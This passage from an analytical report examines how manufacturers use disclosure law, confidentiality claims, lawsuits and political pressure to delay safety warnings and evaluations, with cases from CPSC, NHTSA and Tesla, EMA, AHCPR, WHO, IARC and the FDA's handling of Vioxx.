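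On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 Tread+ machines. By then it had 72 reports, including 29 of injuries to children. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologised and said the company had been wrong to resist. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, partly for failing to report the problem promptly.

Peloton's resistance therefore did not keep the warning from the public. CPSC had strong evidence, including video of a child being pulled under the machine, and it did not have to identify an unfamiliar hazard, as it had with the Rock 'n Play. Peloton was also a famous brand that depended on customers' trust, so a public warning put great pressure on it, whereas an obscure importer might have ignored the same warning.

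### Company Doe and the complaints database

The 2008 law also created a public database, SaferProducts.gov, where consumers, doctors and local officials can report harm from a product. CPSC sends each report to the manufacturer, which can comment on the report or argue that it is materially inaccurate. CPSC then normally publishes the report within a few weeks. The usual section 6(b) procedure does not apply to reports in the database.

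In 2011, the year the database opened, a company learned that CPSC was about to publish a report linking its product to a baby's death. The company sued to stop publication and asked the court to seal the case and hide its name. A judge in Maryland let it proceed as "Company Doe", and in 2012 ruled that the report was misleading and barred CPSC from publishing it. The court redacted so much of its opinion that readers could not tell what the product was or check the reasoning.

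Public Citizen and two other consumer groups challenged the secrecy. In April 2014 a federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held in *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* that the sealing violated the public's constitutional right of access to court records, and that a company's fear for its reputation did not justify it. The company was Ergo Baby, which makes baby carriers. CPSC had dropped its own appeal on the merits, so the report stayed out of the database.

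If the report was wrong, suing in public would spread the false accusation that Ergo Baby was suing to stop. But if the trial is secret, nobody outside the court can judge whether the report was wrong. The appeals court's ruling makes suing much less attractive to a company that wants to keep a report of a death quiet. Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)*, a defence of the section on the law firm's website, acknowledges that litigation reveals the information the company is trying to protect, so any victory would be "pyrrhic".

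### Is it a veto?

Gregg argues that the section gives companies "an effective veto". Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, told Congress in 2019 that people die because of it. They say CPSC has few staff and little money, so the prospect of a dispute leads it to weaken its warnings or leave out names.

Industry lawyers reply that the agency makes every decision. Mintz notes that CPSC can shorten the notice and overrule any objection. The lawyers blame the agency's own management if it stays silent. They also say that the section encourages companies to report problems early. A manufacturer has to report even a suspected defect, and might be slower to do so if every suspicion could be publicized. Gentine (2019), in *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information*, adds that companies almost never sue, and usually try to negotiate a more agreeable version of the disclosure. That is true, but critics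 object to this negotiation because it takes time and happens in private.

The court record supports the industry's reading more than Gregg's. The four cases that Gregg describes all ended badly for the company:

- In 1982 a toy maker, Danara, failed to stop a press release saying that four of its squeeze toys could choke babies.
- In 1989 a maker of foam insulation failed to block the release of records. It feared that people would confuse its foam with a banned type.
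- Also in 1989, a court found that CPSC had broken section 6(b) when it announced that a company's dolls were a banned hazard. The court still refused to order a retraction, because the announcement was not inaccurate or misleading.
- In 1998 an appeals court let CPSC release records about Daisy, which makes air guns.

Gregg cites these cases as evidence that companies use the section for delay. That may be right, but the companies' repeated losses in court show that they do not have a legal veto. However, companies have won other cases, most importantly *GTE Sylvania*, and the cases Gregg cites leave out every warning that CPSC softened or dropped to avoid a dispute.

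### What the surge in warnings shows

Peter Feldman, a Republican who became acting chairman of CPSC in 2025, has long argued that section 6(b) is not a gag rule. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (August 2023), he counted 25 unilateral warnings in two years, compared with few or none from 2013 to 2016, and blamed the earlier scarcity on a lack of will.

CPSC's unilateral warnings rose from 26 in 2023 (Sedgwick, 2025) to about 119 in 2025. In January 2026 CPSC (2026) claimed a record number of these warnings for 2025 but gave only a combined total of 542 recalls and warnings. The estimate of 119 comes from subtracting the 422 recalls counted by Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, from the same source's combined total of 541. *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* (Feldman, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the year's combined total had already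 passed that for all of 2025.

Feldman is right that section 6(b) alone cannot explain why CPSC once issued almost no unilateral warnings, because Congress did not amend the section during these years. But the record is weaker evidence about how CPSC treats a large company that objects, for two reasons.

First, many of these warnings may not have needed the section 6(b) procedure. CPSC can skip it for a product that appears to break a safety rule, such as the Pvauert infant walker that CPSC (2026) warned about. Nearly half of the recalls in 2025 involved products that broke safety rules. Mays gives no such figure for the warnings, but the share could easily be as high.

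Second, many of the companies were unlikely to contest a warning, because an overseas seller with no American office has little reason to hire lawyers in Washington. According to Sedgwick, CPSC issued 28 notices in one week of May 2025, all unilateral and most about Chinese products. Warnings about products with an established importer are a fairer test, and a list of them would be more informative than the annual total. For example, Scripps News' *Nearly 400,000 pressure cookers in American homes could burn you* reports that CPSC warned about 393,000 Power Quick Pot pressure cookers after 24 reports of scalding, because the importer refused a recall.

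In August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers told CPSC that it should have a procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a unilateral warning, Product Safety Letter (2026) reported. The request is hard to reconcile with the industry's earlier argument that CPSC could warn the public whenever it chose. It is still reasonable, because only a finding of urgency allows CPSC to shorten the company's time to reply. But if the procedure were slow, CPSC would lose much of the emergency power that defenders of section 6(b) rely on.

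In August 2025, CPSC meanwhile withdrew its 2014 proposal to simplify its section 6(b) regulation, along with the revised version it had published in 2023. The proposal would have reduced paperwork, partly by cutting repeat notices about the same information. The only reason CPSC gave, in the second notice printed in *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025), was that it had taken no action since February 2023. The change would have mattered more to people requesting records than to parents waiting for an urgent warning. People requesting records still face the delays that Gregg describes, and a rising number of warnings does not help them.

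On this evidence, Section 6(b) lets a company delay a routine disclosure and negotiate its wording, but this is not a veto, because the company can't stop a determined agency from issuing an urgent warning. The law does give a hesitant agency a respectable reason to say nothing. This matters in practice because CPSC's willingness to speak has varied widely from one set of leaders to the next.

### When the agency warns first and proves nothing

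The experience of Leachco, a family company in Oklahoma, shows what manufacturers fear from unilateral warnings. Leachco sold about 180,000 Podsters, which are padded loungers for babies who are awake. In January 2022, CPSC told parents to stop using the Podster after two babies suffocated. The next month the commissioners, including Feldman, voted to bring a case to force a recall. CPSC argued that parents would foreseeably let babies sleep on the Podster even though the label told them not to.

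In July 2024 the administrative judge dismissed the case, finding that CPSC's lawyers had not proved the Podster defective. They appealed. On 16 March 2026 the Commission, by then down to one member, dropped the case and set aside the judge's decision. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots In The Name Of Pragmatism* (2026) lists the Commission's reasons: a new federal standard covered such cushions, Leachco had stopped selling the Podster in 2022, few were likely to remain in use, and CPSC had limited resources. The Commission did not say whether the product was dangerous.

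The only judge to decide the merits ruled for Leachco, but that ruling did not stand. The duty to retract does not help Leachco much, because it applies only if CPSC itself finds the warning inaccurate or misleading. The Commission even cited the 2022 warning as a reason a recall would now add little.

The judge did not find the Podster safe, however. CPSC had to prove a defect to force a recall, but two similar deaths can justify a warning long before anyone can prove one. If CPSC had waited for proof, it would still not have warned the public in 2026. A better safeguard would be a duty to review each unilateral warning by a fixed date and publish the result, including any ruling in the company's favour. That would give companies like Leachco an answer without delaying the first warning.

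### What other regulators do

Most American safety agencies can publicly name a product without first consulting its manufacturer. Gregg cites a congressional comparison of CPSC with ten other major health and safety regulators, all of which had only the usual limits on releasing trade secrets and confidential business information. David Friedman, a former acting head of the road safety regulator NHTSA, said the agency could call for the recall of millions of dangerous Takata airbags because it was free to share what it knew.

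Gentine objects that the comparison is unfair, because car makers must notify NHTSA only once they have identified a safety defect, while CPSC also receives reports of mere suspicions. The objection has some merit, but NHTSA also collects early data on deaths and injuries that people blame on vehicles, and publishes much of it. It posts drivers' complaints and announces investigations by make and model long before it decides whether a defect exists, and readers can understand that an open investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found one.

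The FDA often contacts a manufacturer before it issues a safety notice, and European authorities normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they order a product off the market, unless the matter is urgent. The European requirement applies to orders that the company must obey, whereas Section 6(b) is unusual because it requires the agency to give the company a chance to respond before it can even tell the public what it knows. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would have to decide which of the two to copy.

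## Court actions and political pressure against agencies

Section 6(b) covers only one agency. Companies often try to stop other agencies from releasing information by claiming that it is a business secret. This works less well when an agency has written its own evaluation from published research, so companies and their allies have also tried to cut agencies' budgets and challenged their methods of weighing evidence.

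### When safety data count as business secrets

*Confidential business information* means trade secrets and commercial data that an agency may or must withhold by law. In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers it. For decades, courts usually asked whether releasing the data would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for data on shops' food-stamp revenue. The ruling overturned more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Under the new standard, as described in Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The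 Court did not explain what counts as an assurance.

The new standard depends more on the company's habits than on the consequences of release, so it favors companies that keep everything secret over those that are usually open. A 2016 amendment limits this somewhat by requiring the agency to also reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. But Exemption 4 has no exception for public safety. Agencies generally tell a company when someone requests its data, and the company can sue to prevent the release.

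European Union law differs on this point. An EU agency must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A European researcher can therefore argue that patients' safety outweighs a drug company's interest in secrecy. EU law presumes that the public interest prevails when the information concerns emissions into the environment.

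### Tesla's crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the companies may claim that three fields are confidential: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was within the system's *operational design domain* (the roads and conditions the system was designed for).

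Tesla files about 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Lambert accepts that Tesla's large total may not mean its system is more dangerous, since its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other manufacturers' customers do.

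Lambert's news site, Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to local news stories by place, time and type of car. It linked two reports to fatal crashes in October 2025, in which other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that driver assistance was engaged in both cars. The redacted reports still don't show why the cars stopped or which software they were running.

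These reports are Tesla's own data, but outsiders would need them to do an independent evaluation. NHTSA can read the redacted fields, and the reports helped it build the case for a recall of Tesla's Autopilot system, according to NPR (2025). However, the redactions prevent anyone else from checking whether NHTSA has acted on everything it should.

Tesla told a court that competitors could use its self-driving crash data to judge how well each version of its software works and perhaps count the crashes linked to each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Tesla has a real commercial interest in secrecy, because a competitor could learn which update fixed a fault without paying for the tests. But safety researchers would want to make the same comparison, so Tesla's claim to secrecy becomes stronger as the data become more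 useful for judging safety.

Tesla also says the reporting rule makes its safety record look worse than it is. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, so it probably hears of crashes that other makers miss. This is a good reason to publish miles driven alongside the crashes, but it doesn't justify keeping the narratives secret.

Courts have mostly sided with Tesla and NHTSA, which defended the secrecy together. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington rejected a request for records of how NHTSA had overseen the company. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises the reasoning. Tesla guarded the information even internally, bound outside consultants to secrecy, and had NHTSA's assurance of confidentiality. The requester argued that Tesla's claims had expired because NHTSA had not ruled on them within its 20-day target. The judge replied that information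 stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides, however late that is. Under this reading, an agency can keep a document from the public simply by not getting round to the company's claim. (The judge also let NHTSA withhold its own staff's discussions of whether to investigate. That secrecy protected the agency's deliberations and not Tesla's business.)

The Washington Post sued separately for details of the crashes. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April that the judge had found the narratives and the hardware and software versions confidential, but had found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operational design domain would do harm. This was a small win for the newspaper, because that field can show whether drivers use the system where they shouldn't but not what went wrong. In September, Lambert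 and Popa were still describing reports with all three fields blacked out.

The result was different under the older test for confidentiality. In 2008, an appeals court ruled that the government could not withhold key data on major accidents that car makers had reported to NHTSA, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008).

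In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, two Democratic senators asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much of its reports when the agency's chief counsel can apparently reject confidentiality claims. They also objected to Tesla advertising its system as far safer than human drivers. By their account, Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags had inflated with a broader federal category that includes milder crashes. The redactions keep outsiders from reading reports that might contradict the figures Tesla chooses to publicise.

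NHTSA also weakened its crash-reporting rule in 2025 by cutting back what companies must report about driver-assistance crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that they no longer have to report a crash merely because the car was towed. They must still report it if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, or an airbag inflated. Tesla benefits most because it files most of the reports, but the change applies to every company. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election, but this does not show that Tesla caused the change.

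According to Popa, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, sealed the safety review behind the decision. Sealing a regulator's own evaluation is more serious than Tesla redacting its own reports. People who disagreed with the approval could not check the reasoning behind it, and an EU-wide vote on the system was due that October.

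### Trial reports at the European Medicines Agency

A *clinical study report* is the full account of a drug trial that a company submits to regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and often describes side effects that a journal article leaves out. From 2010 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released these reports on request.

In 2013 the American companies AbbVie and InterMune sued to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing reports on Humira, an arthritis drug, and Esbriet, a lung drug. In April an EU court ordered EMA to withhold the documents until the cases were decided (European Medicines Agency, 2013). According to Chemistry World's *Abbvie and Intermune sue the European Medicines Agency*, the companies said that release would give competitors an unfair advantage, while EMA did not regard clinical trial data as commercially confidential.

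The temporary orders affected many drugs besides these two. Lawyers told EMA that its openness policy could bring more lawsuits, so it began refusing requests for trial data on other approved drugs. *The BMJ* reported this in *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013).

Later that year the vice-president of the EU's highest court annulled the orders and told the lower court to reconsider, according to Pharmafile's *Court annuls EMA data decision*. But EMA said it would not release the documents yet, as BioCentury's *Suits challenging EMA's transparency policy ongoing* reported. AbbVie dropped its suit in 2014 after EMA agreed to some redactions, and InterMune later dropped its own, so neither case produced a final ruling on whether trial reports are confidential.

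Ziegler and colleagues quote a statement in which AbbVie said it supported transparency for the benefit of patients, but not the release of commercial information that adds nothing meaningful to the scientific evaluation of its drugs. The companies' case was stronger than critics allowed. According to Arnold & Porter (2013), a competitor wanted InterMune's data. A competitor could use a full trial report to plan its own trials or seek approval in a country that gives such data little protection. Redacting manufacturing details and limiting commercial use of the reports would address much of that problem. The same report would also still be useful to independent researchers.

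Two later cases did reach a final ruling. PTC Therapeutics sued over a trial report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The animal-health company Intervet sued over three toxicity studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for pets. Court orders kept the documents secret while the cases were pending, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Release of documents on two medicines temporarily halted*.

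The lower court ruled for EMA in both cases in 2018, and the EU's highest court upheld the rulings in January 2020. The judges rejected an adviser's recommendation to presume that such reports are confidential. They held that a company has to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it, which neither company had done. EMA had decided to release PTC's report in late 2015, so PTC kept it secret for more than four years despite losing the case.

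Judges have a good reason to grant such temporary orders, since nobody can make a document secret again after its release, but this also means that a company with a weak case can win a long delay. EMA adopted a better approach in 2014, when it began a policy of publishing trial reports for newly approved drugs without waiting for requests. It suspended most of this work for several years when it moved from London to Amsterdam after Brexit.

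In 2019, the lower EU court also decided two cases about studies of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. In these cases the agency itself, the European Food Safety Authority, had refused to release parts of unpublished company studies, which it had partly relied on in judging glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The court annulled the refusals. It held that the studies concerned emissions into the environment, because farmers spray glyphosate on fields, and that the public was entitled to know the effects of those emissions as well as their amount. The companies' commercial interests therefore could not justify secrecy. The same argument would not support the release of a drug trial report or a review of driving software.

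### Back surgeons, a screw maker and AHCPR

In the 1990s, back surgeons who disliked a study based on published research attacked the agency that had funded it. The main account is *The Messenger under Attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, 1997), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Richard Deyo had led the research and was himself a target, so the article gives his side of events, but public records also document the lawsuit and the fight over the agency's budget.

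In 1989 Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), a small US agency, to find out which treatments work. The agency funded Deyo's team at the University of Washington to study back pain. In 1992 the team reviewed the published studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. They found no randomised trials and no good evidence that fusion worked better than other back surgery for several common conditions. The next year, in a study of older patients, they found that complications were about twice as common when surgeons added fusion to back surgery.

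AHCPR had asked a separate panel of 23 experts, chaired by an orthopaedic surgeon, to write a guideline on acute low back pain. The panel concluded that most patients get better within about a month and that few need surgery. It advised against fusion in the first three months unless the patient had a fracture, a tumour or another serious complication.

The North American Spine Society, which represented many back surgeons, set up a committee that criticised the team's methods and the agency's spending. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, founded a lobbying group that urged Congress to abolish AHCPR.

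In 1994 Sofamor Danek, which made screws that surgeons use to hold vertebrae in place while they fuse, sued to stop AHCPR from publishing the guideline. The FDA had not approved the screws for their most common use, and many patients were suing the makers. The company argued that the panel had broken the federal law on advisory committees, which mining companies also used against the diesel study. The agency published the guideline that December. In 1995 an appeals court ruled against the company because the law covers panels that advise the government, and this panel's job was to advise doctors.

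The campaign in Congress did more damage. The House budget plan for 1996 contained no money for AHCPR. The agency survived with some Republican support, but lost about a fifth of its budget. It stopped writing treatment guidelines in 1996 and began paying outside centres to summarise evidence for others to use. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

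The back surgeons were only partly responsible for this. Republicans had just won control of Congress, wanted to shrink the government, and associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health reform. The agency might have faced a cut even without the surgeons, but they gave its opponents a group of angry doctors to point to. That probably helped turn a general wish to save money into an attempt to close this particular agency.

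Deyo and colleagues link Sofamor Danek to the lawsuit and the surgeons to the lobbying. Both had an interest in fusion surgery, but that does not prove that the company organised the campaign in Congress.

The surgeons were right that a lack of good trials does not prove an operation useless. In a Swedish trial published in 2001, patients with chronic back pain who had a fusion improved more than those who had ordinary physiotherapy. But later trials found that fusion had little advantage over intensive rehabilitation. Another Swedish trial, in 2016, found that adding fusion to surgery for a narrowed spinal canal did not help. Deyo's team was reasonable to urge caution, and the surgeons could have run those trials in the 1990s.

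Deyo's papers stayed in print and doctors could still read the guideline despite the lawsuit and the lobbying. The main effect was on later work, because AHCPR stopped writing guidelines. The number of spinal fusions in the United States rose by 77 percent between 1996 and 2001, but new implants and generous payments also encouraged the operation, so the weakening of AHCPR cannot be blamed for the whole rise.

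### The sugar industry's threat to the World Health Organization

In April 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to publish an expert report on diet and chronic disease. The report recommended that people get less than 10 percent of their energy from *free sugars*, meaning added sugars and those in honey, syrups and fruit juice. The Sugar Association, a US trade group, wrote to WHO's director-general demanding that WHO withdraw it. The association said it would otherwise ask Congress to challenge the $406 million that the United States contributed to WHO.

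The association's scientific objection cited a report by the US Institute of Medicine that had suggested a ceiling of 25 percent for added sugars. But the institute had chosen that figure as the point above which people tend to get too few vitamins and minerals, not as a recommended intake. The association could have made this objection without mentioning WHO's funding, which had nothing to do with whether 10 percent was the right number.

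WHO published the report later that month, and the United States did not withdraw its contribution in response. The industry had more success with the policy that followed. In January 2004, the US health department sent WHO a long critique of the report. That May, WHO's member states adopted a global strategy on diet that told countries to limit free sugars but gave no percentage. Sugar-producing countries had also lobbied against a numerical limit, so the American association was not solely responsible for its omission. WHO made 10 percent a formal recommendation in 2015.

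The threat therefore failed, perhaps partly because newspapers obtained the letter. It is much harder to tell whether such a threat makes an agency more timid about its next report, because agencies rarely record the topics they decide to avoid.

### Petitions under the Data Quality Act

American companies also have a formal way to challenge an agency's evidence. The Data Quality Act, a short provision that Congress put into a spending bill in 2000, requires agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they release and to let affected people request corrections. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official who had become an industry lobbyist, helped write it.

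A company files a petition that identifies the information it disputes and explains why it thinks the information is wrong. The agency usually aims to answer within 60 days, and the company can appeal to more senior officials. Agencies generally post petitions and replies online, so outsiders can judge both.

In *"Data Quality" Law Is Nemesis of Regulation*, a Washington Post article, Rick Weiss (2004) counted 39 petitions with potentially broad effects from the Data Quality Act's first 20 months, excluding those about typing errors and other small mistakes. Industry groups or their lobbyists had filed 32 of the 39.

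One of these concerned atrazine, a weedkiller made by Syngenta. In 2002 the biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that tiny amounts of it disrupted the sexual development of frogs. Tozzi's organization and two farming groups petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that it should not rely on such findings because it had not yet approved a standard test for hormonal effects. When the EPA allowed atrazine to stay on the market in 2003, it said it could not yet use hormone disruption as a basis for regulation.

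The EPA had its own doubts about the frog studies, and other laboratories had trouble reproducing them, so the petition may not have changed the result. But its argument would have worked equally well against a correct finding, because the first studies of a new hazard nearly always come before an official test for it.

Courts have made the Act less powerful than its critics feared. The Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce used it to challenge a federal agency's statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure, and to demand more data from the trial behind them. They sued when the agency refused. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act gives no one a legal right to obtain information or have it corrected. A company can make an agency spend time answering a petition, but it usually can't ask a judge to overrule the answer.

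Petitioning an agency is fairer than threatening its funding because the company has to name an error in public. A petition that identifies a wrong number improves the record, whoever paid for it. But a well-funded trade group can file many petitions, which leaves agency scientists less time for new evaluations.

### IARC and glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO body that classified diesel exhaust, also assesses chemicals in products. In March 2015 a panel of 17 scientists classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a blood cancer) in people, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA.

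In February 2015, before the IARC panel met, Monsanto staff wrote a plan that listed steps to "orchestrate outcry" over the panel's decision. The plan became public through patients' lawsuits. Monsanto's lawyers later demanded documents from panel members. In January 2017 the American Chemistry Council, a trade group to which Monsanto belonged, launched a campaign to change IARC's methods. Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives questioned US funding for IARC, and one committee held a hearing on it in 2018. The documents from the lawsuits tie Monsanto closely to the public campaign, but politicians who disliked regulation had their own reasons to attack IARC.

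Several of the scientific objections were serious. IARC identifies *hazards*, things that can cause cancer at some dose, but does not estimate *risk*, how likely they are to cause it at the doses people encounter. Later in 2015, it put red meat in the same category as glyphosate. A shopper who reads "probably carcinogenic" can easily mistake a hazard for a risk, though regulators know the difference.

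Another objection was that IARC considers only published or publicly available evidence. Regulators in Europe and the United States also examined confidential company studies, and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. IARC's rule lets anyone check its sources, whereas outsiders had to go to court to win access to the company studies. But the rule can exclude good evidence. Aaron Blair, the panel's chairman, knew of unpublished data from a large US study of farmers that showed no link with lymphoma. He later said under oath that the data would have made the panel less likely to reach its conclusion. In 2018 the researchers published results for more than 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides, and reported no overall link between glyphosate and lymphoma.

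Critics also accused the panel of picking the tumour increases that supported its conclusion from the many comparisons in the animal studies, some of which would show increases by chance. Christopher Portier, who had advised the panel, later worked for law firms that were suing Monsanto, which gave the company a fair reason to question his neutrality. In the panel's favour, a 2019 review combined the farmer study with earlier ones and estimated a 41 percent higher risk of lymphoma among the most heavily exposed people. That estimate depends partly on the choice of exposure groups to compare.

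The evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in farmers is weaker than most readers would infer from IARC's classification, but the dispute is about more than science versus activism. Monsanto could have published its own studies in full and asked IARC to reconsider. IARC kept its classification, and lawyers later cited it in thousands of lawsuits.

The campaign may have had more effect on a less famous evaluation, a review of glyphosate that the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a US health agency, planned in 2015. Internal emails show that Monsanto wanted to stop or delay it. According to a Monsanto executive's account of a phone call, Jess Rowland, who oversaw the EPA's work on glyphosate, said he deserved a medal if he could "kill" the review. EPA officials did ask the health agency to hold off, though they had an ordinary reason to do so, since two agencies were assessing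 the same chemical at public expense. The health agency published its draft in April 2019, after a delay of about four years, and noted that some studies had found a link with lymphoma.

### David Graham and Vioxx

An agency can also suppress an evaluation to protect itself. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, studied Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck.

The FDA already had evidence that Vioxx might raise the risk of heart attacks. Merck had compared the drug with naproxen, an older painkiller, in a trial of 8,076 patients, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. According to Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, 0.4 percent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. The journal article presented this as a lower risk with naproxen, which made the danger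 of Vioxx less obvious, and suggested that naproxen protects the heart. An FDA reviewer noted in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this theory. The FDA added information about heart risks to the drug's label in 2002 but left Vioxx on sale.

Graham and colleagues then examined the records of 1.4 million patients at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. Patients on high doses of Vioxx were about three and a half times as likely to develop serious heart disease as those taking Celebrex, a similar drug. Few patients took such high doses, so this estimate was very uncertain. Graham planned to present the results at a conference in France in August 2004 and conclude that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

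Graham told a Senate committee that November that the head of the FDA's new-drug office had suggested in an email that he change his conclusion, because the agency was not considering a warning against the high dose. According to Graham, another manager wanted to bar the presentation altogether and said that Merck needed to know the results. Graham softened the conclusion and presented the study. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September, after its own trial showed more heart attacks and strokes in people taking the drug.

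Graham also submitted the study to the medical journal *The Lancet*, which accepted it. In November Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, contacted the editor, Richard Horton, and raised doubts about the integrity of the data. Graham withdrew the paper shortly before publication, fearing for his job. The Government Accountability Project, a group that helps whistleblowers, said FDA managers had also called it and accused Graham of bullying, without revealing that they were his superiors.

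The FDA said Graham had sent out the paper before finishing the agency's internal review and had not answered colleagues' questions about the analysis. An agency can reasonably check work that carries its name, especially when the work implies that thousands of people have died. But the FDA could have asked for a note saying the conclusions were the authors' own. The suggestion that Graham change a conclusion to match the agency's plans had nothing to do with accuracy.

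In Graham's testimony, the pressure came from FDA managers, not Merck. The manager who wanted to inform Merck was offering a courtesy, which is not evidence that the company had asked for anything. The managers had their own reasons to resist the study, since it implied that they should have acted sooner. Some critics blame the fees that drug companies have paid towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. The fees may make officials more sympathetic to companies in general, but they do not explain this decision.

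Merck did pressure other critics. In January 2001, Stanford professor James Fries complained to the company's chief executive that its staff had been intimidating researchers who raised concerns about Vioxx, including by contacting their superiors. His complaint concerns Merck's treatment of university scientists and is not evidence of what happened inside the FDA.

*The Lancet* published Graham's paper in January 2005. Because Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx, the delay of about two months probably harmed no patients. The earlier attempt to change the conference presentation was more serious, because doctors were still prescribing the drug in August 2004.

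## How often pressure occurs and what it changes

We know about Graham's dispute with the FDA because he testified about it to the Senate. Most of the other cases became public through a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation or a researcher's complaint. These cases show how pressure works but not how often it happens.

### Why the known cases mislead

If a company persuades a researcher to drop a finding and the researcher keeps quiet, reporters have nothing to write about. If the researcher resists, they have a story. The known cases therefore make pressure look less successful than it is. Suppose that companies try to stop 100 findings and succeed with 60. If one success in 20 becomes public, along with half of the failures, outsiders hear of three successes and 20 failures. They would conclude that pressure works 13 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. (I made these numbers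 up, since nobody knows the real ones.)

The cases can also make pressure look more common than it is. Reporters rarely cover a study that the manufacturer disliked but did not contest, so someone who reads only about disputes may assume that manufacturers send a lawyer's letter after every adverse finding.

Counting unpublished studies doesn't show how often manufacturers apply pressure, because researchers abandon many studies without being pressed. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a follow-up of American studies in which journals had rejected only six of the 124 that remained unpublished. In surveys, authors mostly said they had not submitted papers because the results were negative or because they lacked interest, time or other resources. Authors may sometimes lose interest because a sponsor is displeased, but we can't tell that from the absence of a paper.

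### What researchers report about their funders

A better method is to pick a set of studies in advance and ask the people who ran them about interference. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) did this in *He who pays the piper calls the tune* for 208 trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise and sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They asked one author of each trial about seven kinds of interference by funders, including delaying the results, asking for different conclusions and trying to discredit the team.

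Researchers from 104 trials responded to McCrabb and colleagues. Of the 98 who answered the questions about interference, 18 (18 percent) reported at least one kind. Nine reported the most common kind, a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. McCrabb and colleagues did not ask whether these funders had blocked publication or only complained.

None of these reports came from a trial funded by a company alone. This is weak evidence that companies interfere less, because, judging from the published percentages, companies and charities were the sole funders of only about six of the trials analysed. Governments provided most of the money. Interference was somewhat more common when the funder was a body such as a health department or local council (28 percent) than when it was a dedicated research agency (19 percent), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

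Governments have their own reasons to dislike a result, especially if they have already announced the policy under study. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a retired British judge, who found that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed. Replacing company funding with government funding therefore changes who might object to a finding, but does not rule out objections.

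EASE's *Funder interference in addiction research* (2017) summarises an international survey of addiction researchers, who reported interference from commercial and government funders in similar proportions. Of the 941 authors invited, 322 replied, and 117 of those had experienced interference at least once in their research.

Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018), in *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, asked only about companies. They contacted 200 academics who were lead authors on trials of drugs, vaccines and devices that companies had fully funded. Of the 80 who answered, three said the company had delayed publication and nine reported disagreements, which they generally described as minor. One wanted a placebo group to check safety, and the company first refused but then agreed.

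The table adds a 2006 survey of Australian public health researchers, which McCrabb and colleagues also cite. The last column shows how much non-respondents could change each result. The low figure is the result if none of them had encountered the problem, and the high figure is the result if all of them had.

| Survey | Funders | Response rate | Reported a problem | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
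| Australian researchers | Government | 46% | 21%, over five and a half years | 10–64% |
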